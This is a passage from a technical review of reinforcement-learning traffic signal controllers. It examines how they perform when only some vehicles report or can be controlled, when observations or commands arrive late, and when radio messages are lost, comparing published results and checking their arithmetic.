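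When fewer than 20% of vehicles reported, the controller held the same green for very long periods until jams formed on every approach and locked the intersection. It had learned that every phase change wastes time, and it received too few reports to justify one. Ducrocq and Farhi recommend a maximum green time to force the signal through its cycle, which would make it behave like a fixed-time signal when almost no vehicles report.

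Oak Ridge National Laboratory's results were less encouraging. In *Investigating the Impact of Connected Vehicle Market Share*, Aziz, Wang and colleagues simulated four intersections on Lankershim Boulevard in California and 20 in downtown Springfield, Illinois. Once at least 40% of vehicles were connected, travel time, queuing time and energy use improved as the share rose. Below 40%, results showed no clear trend and varied more widely, which they suggest may be a sign of instability in the controller.

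The difference probably comes more from design than from a natural limit at 40%. According to Mo and colleagues, the Oak Ridge controller treated the last stopped car with a radio as the end of the queue. When 20% of cars have radios, this method measures a ten-car queue as 6.4 cars on average. The controller's reward also left out cars without radios, and it trained with every vehicle reporting but ran with fewer.

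The threshold also varies among rule-based controllers. Mo and colleagues list the smallest share at which each of several designs beat its baseline, and the figures range from below 10% to 40%. The baselines range from fixed plans to actuated control, so part of that variation arises because some were harder to beat than others.

### Training at one share and running at another

The share of vehicles that report on a real road will change over the years as people replace their cars. Mo and colleagues trained several controllers at a 10% share on the grid of four intersections, tested them at higher shares without retraining, and found that more reports can do harm rather than help.

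| Reporting share in the test | CVLight, average delay (s) | PressLight, average delay (s) | Deep Q-network, average delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 100% | 4.1 | 9.1 | 33.4 |

Guo and colleagues compared CoTV with PressLight, a learned signal controller. Delay under PressLight nearly doubled as the share rose to 100%. It rose sixfold under the deep Q-network, a standard learning method that estimates the value of each action.

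A likely reason is that the same vehicle count represents different amounts of traffic depending on the share of cars that report. At a 10% share, each report represents about ten cars, so a network trained at that share receives counts about ten times as high for the same traffic when every car reports. CVLight's average delay per reporting car avoids this problem because it stays about the same whether one car in the lane reports or all of them do. Mo and colleagues also credit this input for CVLight's steady results.

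Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues found that controllers tolerated smaller changes in the share of reporting vehicles better. A controller trained at a 20% share stayed close to the best achievable result at shares from 10 to 40%, and one trained at 80% did so from 50 to 100%. The controller trained at 20% coped better with an increase than with a decrease, so they advise engineers who are unsure of the share to guess low. Ducrocq and Farhi avoid the guess by drawing a new share for each training episode, though a single set of rules must then work for every share.

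Fixed limits on the signal, such as a maximum green time, can prevent some of the added delay, especially when few vehicles report. When Mo and colleagues raised the maximum green from 40 to 120 seconds with 10% of vehicles reporting, delay rose from 4.5 to 5.2 seconds under CVLight and from 5.4 to 10.8 seconds under the deep Q-network. With 30% reporting, the same change made almost no difference to CVLight.

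### Combining radio with road detectors

Many intersections already have detectors in the road. A detector counts every vehicle that passes over it, with or without a radio, but gives no information about the rest of the lane. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) describes a controller, Com-MP, that combines detector counts with reports from vehicles that have radios.

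Com-MP builds on max pressure, a written rule that compares the traffic waiting to leave a road with the traffic on the roads it would enter, and gives green to the phase with the greatest difference. One version of the rule measures traffic by detector counts, divided by the length of the road. The other adds up the time that each reporting car has spent on the road, as a multiple of the time the trip would take with no traffic. Each version scores every phase, and Com-MP rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1. It then combines them:

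score = (1 − α) × detector score + α × radio score

Only α is learned. Every 15 seconds, a neural network at each intersection sets α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose the main road scores 1 by detector and 0 by radio, while a left turn scores 0.6 and 1. With α at 0.25, the main road wins, 0.75 to 0.70. With α at 0.75, the left turn wins, 0.90 to 0.25. The network can affect the choice of phase only by shifting the balance between two written rules.

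This restriction allows Zhu and Tan to prove that, whatever the controller has learned, the average number of vehicles in the road network stays finite over time. The result holds for any level of demand that some permitted signal plan could serve with capacity to spare. The proof assumes, among other things, that no phase stays red beyond a set maximum, which was 180 seconds in the tests. It rules out endlessly growing queues, but queues can still be long, and it does not cover braking, red-light running or collisions.

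The tests used a simulated network of 45 intersections in Qinzhou, China, over three hours in which the share of vehicles reporting went from 20% to 40% and then to 30%. Average delay was 193 seconds with detectors alone, 178 with radio alone and 163 with Com-MP. The best fixed value of α gave 175 seconds, so adapting the balance to local conditions brought most of the improvement over radio alone. Stops per vehicle did not improve, at 4.41 under Com-MP and 4.36 with radio alone, so the shorter delay is not evidence of less braking.

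Zhu and Tan then made the detectors miss vehicles on 30% of lanes. As the miss rate on those lanes rose from 10 to 50%, delay with detectors alone rose from 194 to 221 seconds, or 14%. Delay under Com-MP rose from 164 to 168 seconds, or 2%. Spreading a fixed miss rate over more lanes had little effect on delay in either case.

In another test, they removed the detectors from some intersections. Com-MP's delay was 177 seconds with detectors at 10% of intersections, hardly better than with radio alone, and 164 seconds with detectors at 90%. Com-MP therefore needs detectors at most intersections to keep its advantage, even though it tolerates faults in them.

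When the reporting share rose to between 40 and 70%, radio alone improved from 178 to 166 seconds, while Com-MP improved only from 163 to 161. Com-MP's improvement is smaller than the 3.8-second spread across the five runs at the lower share. If most cars had radios, the detectors would add little on an ordinary day. They would still be useful as a backup, since Com-MP relies entirely on one source if the other has no usable data.

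If both sources fail, the controller uses a preset fallback. The tests degraded only one source at a time, but a fault in the roadside cabinet could disable both at once. The quality of the fallback would then matter more than anything the network had learned.

### Vehicles that report their neighbours

An automated car can report itself and other vehicles that its cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detect, including those without radios. The share of vehicles reported can therefore be far higher than the share equipped to report.

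*A cooperative perception based adaptive signal control under early deployment* (Li, Zhu and Feng, 2024) applies this idea to a single intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In the simulation, each equipped car reports everything within 80 metres. Coverage rises quickly as the share of equipped cars grows from 1% to 10%, and is almost complete at 50%.

At 1%, though, the reported vehicles all cluster around one or two equipped cars, so the controller may have complete data on one approach and none on the others. A controller trained on these reports alone had an average delay of 56 seconds at normal peak demand, compared with 40 seconds for actuated control.

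Li and colleagues therefore added a traffic-flow model to fill the gaps. It divides each lane into cells about 18 metres long and updates the number of vehicles in each one every second:

vehicles next second = vehicles now + vehicles entering − vehicles leaving

The number of vehicles that can move from one cell to the next depends on how many are in the first cell, how much room the next one has, and the road's capacity, which is half a vehicle per second in each lane. Loop detectors at the entrance to each approach count the vehicles coming in. Where an equipped car's sensors cover a cell, their count replaces the model's estimate. If the model estimates two cars in a cell and a passing equipped car detects none, the model resets the count to zero and continues from there.

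| Controller | 1% equipped (s) | 3% equipped (s) | 10% equipped (s) | 50% equipped (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, reports only, normal peak | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| Learned, with flow model, normal peak | 27.5 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Learned, reports only, 20% more traffic | 83.7 | 49.1 | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| Learned, with flow model, 20% more traffic | 40.5 | 36.3 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

The model halved delay when 1% of cars were equipped and made no difference from about 10% upwards. The model works from loop detectors on every approach, and Li and colleagues did not test it with no equipped cars, so the result does not show that one equipped car in a hundred is enough to run a signal. At normal peak demand, raising the equipped share from 1 to 50% cut delay by only about a second, so most of the useful information probably came from the detectors. In heavier traffic the equipped cars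 contributed more, and raising their share from 1 to 10% cut delay from 41 to 33 seconds.

These runs assumed perfect sensors. Li and colleagues repeated the heavy-traffic case with sensors that detected 92% of vehicles within 30 metres, 77% between 30 and 50 metres, and 57% beyond that. They also improved the flow model to allow for missed vehicles, for example by adding the undetected cars that must stand between two stopped ones. Delay was then about the same as with perfect sensors.

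The flow model can also be wrong. When Li and colleagues set its free-flow speed to 10.9 metres per second instead of the correct 17.9, performance worsened when 1% of vehicles reported but hardly changed above 3%, because more frequent reports corrected the model's errors.

### When only some vehicles can be controlled

The same sampling arithmetic applies to the share of cars that can be controlled. If 5% of cars take their speed from the controller, a queue of ten cars has a 40% chance of containing at least one of them and a 5% chance of having one at the front. How much a controlled car can do from the front of the queue depends on whether there is a traffic signal.

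*Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates intersections in Colorado Springs with the traffic signals removed, using traffic volumes from the city's records. Each automated car, or "robot vehicle", decides within 30 metres of the intersection whether to stop or go. If it stops, the human drivers behind it must stop too, so it controls traffic in its lane as a signal would.

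No lasting congestion formed at 700 vehicles an hour when 5% of them were robot vehicles, whereas it formed at 200 an hour when there were none. At the higher flow, 5% is about one robot vehicle every 100 seconds across all approaches to the intersection combined.

The comparison, however, is with an intersection without any control. Robot vehicles reduced average waiting time relative to traffic lights only when they made up more than 60% of vehicles. At one intersection, waiting was 26% shorter than with lights at a 70% share and 41% shorter at 90%. Removing working signals at a 5% share would therefore not reduce waiting time, but robot vehicles could be useful if the signals lost power.

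Wang and colleagues switched off the traffic lights during a run, and the robot vehicles took over and kept traffic flowing. In another test, the share of robot vehicles suddenly dropped from 90% to 50%, and traffic remained stable.

A low share of robot vehicles also reduces what they can observe. Each robot vehicle estimates queues partly from the others' messages, and human-driven cars send none. Wang and colleagues note that the vehicles may underestimate queues and waiting times when most nearby cars have human drivers. In this design, the same vehicles report and are controlled, so varying their share cannot separate the effect of less reporting from that of less control.

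To assess safety, Wang and colleagues counted how often robot vehicles chose to enter the intersection on crossing paths. This happened in about 6% of decisions when robot vehicles made up 60% of traffic, under 4% at 80% and under 3% at 100%. A separate mechanism resolves these conflicts, and emergency braking overrides the learned choice if a collision is near.

The falling rate overstates the improvement, because more robot vehicles make more decisions. If each makes the same number, conflicting choices per 100 vehicles fall only from about 3.6 at a 60% share to 3 at 100%. The measure also leaves out human drivers' choices, so it can't be compared with a count of low TTC events.

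Where traffic signals remain, controlling a larger share of vehicles mostly makes traffic smoother. In HONEST-CAV's tests, for example, idling fell steadily as that share grew. It is harder to establish whether traffic also becomes safer. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* unusually includes safety directly in its cost function, as a weighted sum of red-light violations, TTC conflicts and hard braking. This sum is added to terms for delay and unfairness, so the controller may allow some extra violations if that cuts delay enough. The paper's main results are 24% less delay and up to 29% fewer violations than traditional methods.

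The simulation gives CAVs a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and human drivers 1.5 seconds. If results improve as the share of controlled vehicles rises, some of the improvement will therefore come from faster reactions, regardless of what the controller has learned.

The other concerns chance, because violations are rare and their number varies from run to run. If they occur independently, a 29% drop is more than twice its standard deviation only when the baseline has about 80 violations or more. With 20 violations in the baseline and 14 under the new controller, chance alone would often produce a difference about that large. Differences between one share of controlled vehicles and the next are usually smaller and need even larger counts to detect, so a rise in violations at a single share may be noise.

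### When some approaches go unseen

All the sampling calculations above gave each vehicle the same chance of having a radio. Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues, Mo and colleagues, and Li and colleagues did the same in their simulators. On real roads, radios are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A bus company or delivery firm may equip its whole fleet at once and send it along the same few roads. Newer cars are more likely to have radios, so the share of vehicles with them may be lower on roads from poorer neighbourhoods.

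Suppose two approaches carry equal traffic, but 38% of vehicles report on the first and 2% on the second. The average is 20%, which Ducrocq and Farhi would call acceptable. With ten cars waiting on each approach, the chance of receiving no report is below 1% on the first and 82% on the second. A controller that divides the number of reporting cars by the average share would estimate, on average, 19 cars on the first approach and one on the second.

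Longer queues fix errors from random sampling but not this error, because the estimates stay in the same wrong proportion. A learned controller trained with evenly spread radios would probably make a similar mistake, and it would have no explicit share for an engineer to correct.

Li and colleagues' simulation shows that a signal controller can fail to serve an approach it has no data on. With 1% of vehicles equipped and heavy demand, the controller without the flow model gave the southbound side road green only when a vehicle there sent a report. A 40-second maximum green did not solve the problem, because the intersection had three phases and the controller could switch to either of the other two when one reached its maximum. The green could therefore alternate between the main road and the northbound approach while southbound drivers waited.

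A maximum red, as in Com-MP, guarantees every phase a turn. So does a maximum green combined with a fixed order of phases.

Average delay hides such cases. If 5% of drivers use an approach and their delay rises from 40 to 120 seconds, the average for the whole intersection rises by only four seconds. An improvement on the main road could easily offset that increase. Delay on the worst approach and the longest wait of any driver would be better tests.

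Comparing average waits between groups of vehicles can also miss a neglected approach. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* measures unfairness as the difference between the average waits of human-driven vehicles and CAVs, divided by the longer of the two. For example, average waits of 30 and 20 seconds give 0.33. If both groups use the neglected approach equally, the measure is zero however long they wait there. The paper also reports a fairness ratio of 1.59, which must be a different measure because this one cannot exceed 1.

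Even when radios are evenly spread, drivers who have one wait less. Zhang, Ishikawa and colleagues found this in light and medium traffic, although the reward gave every vehicle equal weight. They present the shorter wait as an incentive to buy the equipment and as the basis of a business model, but it leaves people who cannot afford a newer car waiting longer. Pedestrians usually have no radio and depend on push buttons or a fixed place in the signal cycle.

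A basic detector on every approach would prevent the longest waits, because the signal would register that someone is waiting. Several days of counts would also show what share of vehicles report on each approach, so the controller could scale each queue by that approach's share. Without a detector, a driver on an unreported approach may face red for as long as the rules allow. Com-MP's limit is three minutes, which is long enough for some drivers to decide that the signal is broken and cross on red. None of the partial-reporting studies measured how often that would happen.

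## Late observations and late signal changes

Even if every vehicle has a radio, a signal can serve the wrong approach because its data are old or because its commands take effect late. Papers use "delay" for both problems, and for lags ranging from a few milliseconds to a minute. These delays have different causes, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Three delays of different lengths

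Radio latency, the time a message takes to travel from one radio to another, is usually measured in milliseconds. A car at 20 metres per second covers one metre in 50 milliseconds, which hardly changes a queue count. None of the experiments below tested a delay this short on its own.

Processing can add up to several seconds of delay, especially if the controller runs on a distant server instead of in the roadside cabinet. *Using AI for Mitigating the Impact of Network Delay* (Zhang, Zhou and Tonguz, 2020) studies the delay from vehicles to a cloud server and from the server to the signal. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control under Communication Delays* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers only late observations.

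The longest wait comes after the controller has chosen a phase. Many signals show a countdown before they change, so a requested phase may take tens of seconds to start. *Mitigating Action Hysteresis in Traffic Signal Control with Traffic Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a countdown of 10 seconds, and *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested waits of 20 to 60 seconds. In *Control of a Mixed Autonomy Signalised Urban Intersection* (Salvato, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the controller chooses each phase early so that automated vehicles can prepare.

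The countdown is a safety measure. Han and colleagues argue that it warns drivers and pedestrians without taking green time from traffic, unlike a longer yellow or an extra all-red interval. In their design, the signal ignores new commands during the countdown and until the minimum green has passed. A longer countdown gives road users more warning, but the controller must decide earlier, with less information about the traffic it will serve.

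### Deciding for a later state

Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, describe a decision process in which every action takes effect exactly m steps after the controller chooses it. At any moment, m earlier actions are still pending. To decide well, the controller needs the current state and all of these actions:

x_t = (s_t, a_{t−m}, …, a_{t−1})

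Here s_t is the state at step t, and a_{t−m} is the oldest pending action, which takes effect next. If a signal controller chooses an action every 10 seconds and each action takes effect 20 seconds later, m is 2.

Late observations cause the same problem. If the data are m steps old, they don't include the effects of the commands given since then. The controller again needs the old state and a list of the later commands. Derman and colleagues treat the two kinds of delay as equivalent, so data that arrive two seconds late and commands that arrive three seconds late count as a single five-second delay.

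A small example shows how an old queue measurement can lead to a poor signal choice. Two roads cross. Every 10 seconds, one car arrives on the north-south road and three arrive on the east-west road, while a green lets five cars leave. The signal controller makes a decision every 10 seconds, each decision takes effect 20 seconds later, and two north-south greens are already pending. The example ignores yellow and red clearance time.

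| Time | North-south queue | East-west queue | Green for the next 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 6 | North-south, already pending |
| 10 s | 6 | 9 | North-south, already pending |
| 20 s | 2 | 12 | The decision made at 0 s |

At time zero, a controller that serves the longer queue observes 10 cars waiting north-south and 6 east-west, so it orders another north-south green. When that green starts, 2 cars are waiting north-south and 12 east-west. The controller first observes a longer east-west queue at 10 seconds, so the east-west green starts at 30 seconds, when 15 cars are waiting east-west.

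Now suppose that two east-west greens were pending at time zero. After 20 seconds, 12 cars would be waiting on the north-south road and two on the east-west road, so a north-south green would be the right choice. The starting queues are the same in both cases, but the right decisions are opposite, and a controller can distinguish the cases only if its inputs include the pending commands.

The most direct remedy is to add the pending actions to the inputs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With eight phases and six pending decisions, there are 8^6, or 262,144, possible lists of pending actions for every traffic state. In a maze test by Derman and colleagues, a program that stored a value for every combination ran out of memory at a delay of 25 steps. The method remains practical for a signal that only keeps or switches its phase and has two decisions pending, because there are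 only four possible lists.

How much a delay costs also depends on how predictable the system is. Derman and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two states and moves from one to the other with probability p at each step, where p is at least one half. An action earns a point if it matches the state in which it takes effect. Under the best fixed rule, the fraction of actions that match is

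fraction = (1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

With a delay of six steps, the fraction is 94% if p is 0.99 and 63% if p is 0.9. If p is 0.5, each new state is a coin toss, and even one step of delay reduces the fraction to 50%. In traffic, a long queue empties at a fairly steady rate, but the next arrival on a quiet road is hard to predict.

### Predicting the traffic a decision will meet

Delayed-Q, the method that Derman and colleagues propose, uses the pending actions to predict the state in which a new action will take effect. It has a forward model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and a Q-network, which estimates the value of each action in a given state. At each decision, the program starts from the latest state and applies the forward model once for every pending action. With three pending, the steps are

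ŝ_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_{t−3})
ŝ_{t+2} = f(ŝ_{t+1}, a_{t−2})
ŝ_{t+3} = f(ŝ_{t+2}, a_{t−1})

The Q-network then picks the best action for the last of these states. In the two-road example, an accurate forward model would predict that queues of 10 and 6 would become 6 and 9, then 2 and 12. The controller would order an east-west green at time zero, 10 seconds earlier than before.

During training, the program pairs each action with the state in which it took effect, so the Q-network learns as if there were no delay. The forward model learns from single steps. Neither network is specific to one delay, and a longer delay only requires the forward model to make more predictions in a row. Derman and colleagues trained the method with a delay of 10 steps and tested it with delays of 5 to 15. Performance depended on the delay in the test, but having trained with a different delay did not reduce it further.

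Oblivious-Q trains with the delay present but makes no prediction. It chooses each action from the latest observation, as though the action would take effect at once. In the two-road example, with queues of 10 and 6, whether a north-south green is a good choice would depend on the commands still pending. The program does not receive those commands as inputs, so it can learn only the average result.

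Derman and colleagues compared the methods on mazes, two physical control tasks and eight Atari games. Delayed-Q did best in 39 of 42 experiments, while Oblivious-Q failed in every maze run that had a delay. In the Atari games, however, the forward model was the game simulator, and road authorities have no equivalent for their streets. In a pole-balancing task where the model was learned, a perfect model could have improved the reward by 20 to 30%.

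A single predicted state can also mislead when two very different futures are possible. Suppose 12 cars are approaching the previous intersection and will either all get through on green or all stop at red. An average forecast of six cars would be wrong in both cases.

Han and colleagues designed PRLight for signals with a countdown. It predicts the traffic at the end of the countdown in one step instead of working through the pending actions. The inputs are the average speed, traffic volume and queue length in nearby lanes, arranged as a graph that links each lane to the lanes its traffic can enter. A link has full weight while more than 10 seconds of green remain and no weight on red. During the last 10 seconds of green, the weight falls in proportion to the time left, so it is 0.4 when four seconds remain. One neural network predicts these measurements 10 seconds ahead, and another uses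 the prediction to choose whether to keep or switch the phase.

In a simulated network with four signals, vehicles spent 55.3% of their travel time waiting with the prediction and 58.3% without it. In a network based on Xiaoshan, China, with 27 signals, they spent 31.5% with it and 33.1% without it. The countdown most harmed a rule-based controller that responds to current traffic. In both networks, vehicles waited longer under that controller than under a fixed plan. The countdown has almost no effect on a fixed plan, because the signals change on schedule either way.

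PRLight's forecast ignores decisions at neighbouring signals. Han and colleagues justify this with data in which changes in overall traffic volume took about 10 minutes to pass from one road to the next. But a group of cars travelling at 14 metres per second reaches a signal 300 metres away in 21 seconds, so a neighbouring signal's decision could matter if the delay is longer than the 10 seconds they tested.

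DelayLight, a framework by Pang and colleagues, chooses actions in two stages. The first stage forecasts traffic from past and current data and proposes an action. The second adjusts it using current measurements and traffic rules written by people. The rules might prevent an obviously poor choice, such as extending a green for an empty lane, but they depend on the same late data. The stages are modular, so engineers can fit them to roadside computers with different processing power.

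### The Sim2Signal delay test

Al Rafi and colleagues compared Delayed-Q, PRLight and Oblivious-Q on ten simulated road networks with one to 16 signals, based on places in the United States, Germany and China. They trained the controllers in the CityFlow simulator, then ran them in SUMO, a second simulator used in place of real streets. Without any delay, average travel times in the two simulators differed by at most about 19 seconds.

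The controllers made a decision every 10 seconds, and each decision took effect after 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds, so two to six decisions were pending at a time. All the methods assumed a 20-second delay, even when the actual delay was longer. The comparison also included Ignore-Delay, which trains a controller further in a simulator with no delay.

The table shows the median extra travel time relative to the training simulator, over the 40 combinations of network and delay. One column is for controllers based on a deep Q-network and the other is for PressLight.

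| Method | Deep Q-network, extra travel time (s) | PressLight, extra travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 466 | 499 |
| Ignore-Delay | 341 | 405 |
| Oblivious-Q | 350 | 385 |
| Delayed-Q | 60 | 66 |
| PRLight | 61 | 79 |

No other mismatch in the benchmark, which also covers faulty sensors and different driving behaviour, caused a larger median loss than delay. At a single intersection in Tempe, Arizona, trips averaged 143 seconds in the training simulator. With a 20-second delay, they averaged 516 seconds without correction, 509 with Oblivious-Q and 167 with Delayed-Q.

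Oblivious-Q did about as well as Ignore-Delay, which was trained without the delay. Most of Oblivious-Q's improvement may therefore come from extra training in general. Training with a delay seems to help a controller little if it cannot take the pending commands into account.

Delay also harms controllers that don't use learning. At the Tempe intersection, the average trip took 567 seconds under max pressure, the rule on which Com-MP builds, with a 20-second delay, compared with about 150 seconds without one.

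A fixed plan runs on its own clock, so this delay does not affect it. Al Rafi and colleagues tested a fixed plan with 30-second phases on the same networks. With a 20-second delay, the uncorrected deep Q-network had longer average trips than the plan on all ten networks, while Delayed-Q beat the plan on six and PRLight beat it on eight. With a 60-second delay, Delayed-Q and PRLight each beat the plan on only three. Prediction recovers most of the performance lost to the delay, but a learned controller may not be worth using if the delay is long enough.

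Delayed-Q reduced travel time in every combination of network, delay and base controller, but by very different amounts. At the single intersection in Hangzhou, an uncorrected 20-second delay added 243 seconds to the average trip, and with Delayed-Q the same delay added 213 seconds. When PressLight was the base controller there, Oblivious-Q did better than Delayed-Q at every delay.

With the deep Q-network, the median loss under Delayed-Q rose from 22 seconds at a 20-second delay to 85 seconds at a 60-second delay. A longer forecast is harder, and the method was also predicting only 20 seconds ahead when it needed to predict 60. The experiment cannot separate these causes because no version predicted 60 seconds ahead.

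Each result comes from one random seed, so the small differences between Delayed-Q and PRLight may be due to chance. Some uncorrected results are also erratic: at one Bullhead City intersection, trips averaged 2,171 seconds with a 20-second delay but 845 seconds with a 60-second delay. The delay tests are strong evidence that a long delay slows traffic, but they recorded only travel time, queues and the number of vehicles served, not conflicts, so they don't show whether it makes traffic more dangerous.

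### When the delay varies

Delayed-Q and PRLight require a known prediction horizon. On a real network, the delay varies from message to message, so one car's position may be 0.1 seconds old and another's two seconds old. A controller that treats these positions as simultaneous may be using an arrangement of cars that never existed.

Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second sends its position at 0 seconds and again at 1 second. The first message takes 2.5 seconds to arrive and the second takes 0.5, so the older position arrives last. A controller that keeps the latest position to arrive would move its record of the car back 20 metres. If "keep" and "switch" commands arrive in the wrong order, the signal changes at the wrong time.

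Variable delay also makes training harder. If an action sometimes takes effect after one step and sometimes after four, the learning program cannot easily match each reward to the action that produced it. The number of pending actions also varies, but a standard neural network needs a fixed number of inputs.

Zhang, Zhou and Tonguz remove the variation in delay by making every message wait as long as the slowest one. Each message carries a timestamp, and engineers set a maximum delay for each direction. Suppose the maximum is one second from the vehicles to the server and two seconds from the server to the signal. At 12:00:00, the server uses the messages stamped 11:59:59 to decide what the signal will do at 12:00:02. It also uses the decisions it has already made for the seconds in between. The signal holds the command until the stamped time, so every decision takes effect exactly three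 seconds after the observations it is based on.

They tested this method at one simulated intersection. In their results, waiting time rose only a little for total delays of up to two seconds, although they give the limit as three seconds in their conclusion. In light traffic, waiting time stopped rising at a delay of about four seconds, when it was about 50% longer than with no delay. It stopped rising because the controller had learned to behave like a well-tuned fixed plan. In heavy traffic, waiting time rose by less than 30% at most, because the position of any one car matters less when there are many.

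This failure is much milder than the one in Sim2Signal, where the uncorrected controllers did far worse than a fixed plan. Zhang, Zhou and Tonguz trained their controller with the delay and included the pending decisions in its inputs, which probably lets it keep a regular cycle even when the traffic data are too old to use. They also kept the best of three training runs for each level of traffic, so a typical run would do worse.

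The method depends on a good choice of maximum delay. Zhang, Zhou and Tonguz consider a poor network with an average latency of half a second and calculate that a car sending ten messages a second would have one take more than three seconds about once every 5,200 years. That figure relies on their choice of a Rayleigh distribution, in which very long delays are extremely rare. With an exponential distribution and the same average, about one message in 400 would take more than three seconds, or one every 40 seconds. Engineers would need measurements of the slowest messages to choose the maximum delay, because the average alone doesn't show how often long delays occur.

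A missed deadline is most dangerous with virtual traffic lights, which appear on a display inside each vehicle instead of on a pole. Zhang, Zhou and Tonguz developed the method mainly for these lights. If a command reaches one vehicle late, two drivers on crossing roads could both see a green light. Timestamps let all the displays change together only if the command reaches every vehicle in time. A display would also need to turn red by itself when no new command arrives. At an ordinary signal, everyone sees the same lamps, so a late command mostly causes extra waiting.

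The controller can also use each message as soon as it arrives and correct it for its age. If a car's report is half a second old and gives a speed of 20 metres per second, the controller can estimate that the car is now 10 metres further forward. Derman and colleagues suggest that their forward model could also handle a varying delay by predicting more or fewer steps, but their experiments used a constant delay within each run.

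Both approaches require synchronised clocks. If a car's clock is half a second slow, its messages appear half a second older than they are, and the correction places the car 10 metres too far forward. If the clocks in two virtual traffic lights differ by one second, one driver's green could start a second early relative to the other's red, which would cancel a one-second red clearance. Synchronising every clock to a common source, such as satellite time, removes these errors. The controller can then calculate the age of each report, but it still has to predict what has happened since.

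### Delaying a decision on purpose

A delay between a signal's decision and the signal change can be useful if vehicles learn of the decision in advance. Salvato and colleagues divide time into blocks of equal length. At the start of each block, the signal decides which lanes will have green several blocks later and immediately sends the decision to automated vehicles. With 10-second blocks and a delay of two blocks, a vehicle would have 20 seconds' notice, enough to plan over 280 metres at 14 metres per second.

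The signal learns from the queue in each lane, and its reward depends on how the queues change from one decision to the next. An automated vehicle with open road ahead looks for the acceleration u(t) that minimizes

½ ∫ u(t)² dt

while still bringing it to the intersection during the green block. Gentle changes of speed cost little under this formula and sharp ones cost a lot. If the light will be red, the vehicle plans to stop some distance before the line, which leaves room to reach full speed before it enters on the next green.

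In simulations with equal numbers of automated and human-driven vehicles, queues remained stable and the automated vehicles changed speed far less than the human-driven ones. These automated vehicles receive a final decision, whereas HONEST-CAV's announced greens can change during a cycle. Making the decision final leaves the signal somewhat less flexible, because its timing must be set before the traffic it serves arrives. Salvato and colleagues point out that a longer delay makes a suitable speed plan easier to find, but that too long a delay defeats its purpose.

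The speed plan also removes a safety margin. A car starting from rest at a green light takes a moment to enter the intersection, which gives a late crossing vehicle time to clear. That time is lost when a car arrives at full speed just as the light turns green. The traffic model has an amber interval but no red clearance, so a street version would need to add red clearance and have vehicles plan to arrive after it ends.

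## Lost messages and limited bandwidth

A controller can use a late message's timestamp to allow for its age, but it has to act without a message that never arrives. Packet loss is the fraction of sent messages that never reach the receiver in usable form. The harm depends on this fraction, on how long the gaps last, and on what the controller uses in place of the missing data.

Many studies of learned signal control still omit packet loss. For example, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes a controller that relies on fixed sensors, and leaves latency and packet loss to future work.

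### How messages get lost

A radio signal weakens with distance and when something blocks its path. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-MARL*, used a common formula for this when they simulated connected vehicles on a highway:

PL = A₀ + 10n log₁₀(d / d₀) + X

PL is the drop in signal strength in decibels, d is the distance between the radios, and A₀ is the drop at a reference distance d₀. The exponent n, 2.15 on a highway, sets how quickly the signal fades with distance. X is a random term, with a standard deviation of 3 decibels, that represents trees, buildings and other vehicles in the way. Doubling the distance weakens the signal by 6.5 decibels, to less than a quarter of its power. An obstruction one standard deviation worse than average halves the remaining power. At an urban intersection, a corner building or a truck in the next lane can weaken the signal much more than that.

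Messages can also collide. Radios on a shared channel take turns by waiting until they detect no other transmission. Two cars on crossing streets may not detect each other because a building is between them, so both transmit at once. The roadside unit at the corner is in range of both and may be unable to decode either message. This happens more often when there are more cars.

*AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) cites loss rates of 5 to 30% on wireless links between robots. Rates on the street depend on the site, so engineers need field measurements to know the rate at a particular intersection.

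### Single losses and bursts

In the simplest model, each message is lost independently with probability p, so the probability of losing all of the next k messages is p^k.

A truck that blocks one message will probably block the next one too. The Gilbert-Elliott model allows for this by giving the channel two states, good and bad. The channel switches between them at random, losing few messages in the good state and most in the bad one.

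In an extreme case, the bad state loses every message and the good state loses none. If the average loss is 30% and bad spells last ten messages on average, each loss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the chance of losing the next k messages is 0.3 × 0.9^(k−1).

| Losses in a row from a given moment | Independent losses | Losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 27% |
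| 5 | 0.24% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 12% |

When 30% of messages are lost at a rate of ten messages a second, a run of five or more lost messages begins about once a minute if losses are independent and about once every five seconds if they come in bursts. Test results that give only "30% packet loss" could describe either channel.

Signal controllers are partly protected from message loss because they make decisions infrequently. If a controller decides every ten seconds, each car has sent it 100 messages since the last decision, and even with these bursts the chance of losing all 100 is about one in 100,000. A one-second burst matters much more to a car following another closely, which must react within a fraction of a second. However, a truck parked beside the roadside unit could block messages from most of an approach for minutes and leave the signal with no data on that road.

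Bansal and Gangwani compared the two models in a simple simulation. Four robots on a grid received a series of destinations by radio and had to visit each one. They reached 96.7% of the destinations with a perfect channel and 3.6% when they received no messages and wandered at random. The bursty channel lost 2% of messages in its good state and 95% in its bad state. Bansal and Gangwani also tried sending every message twice.

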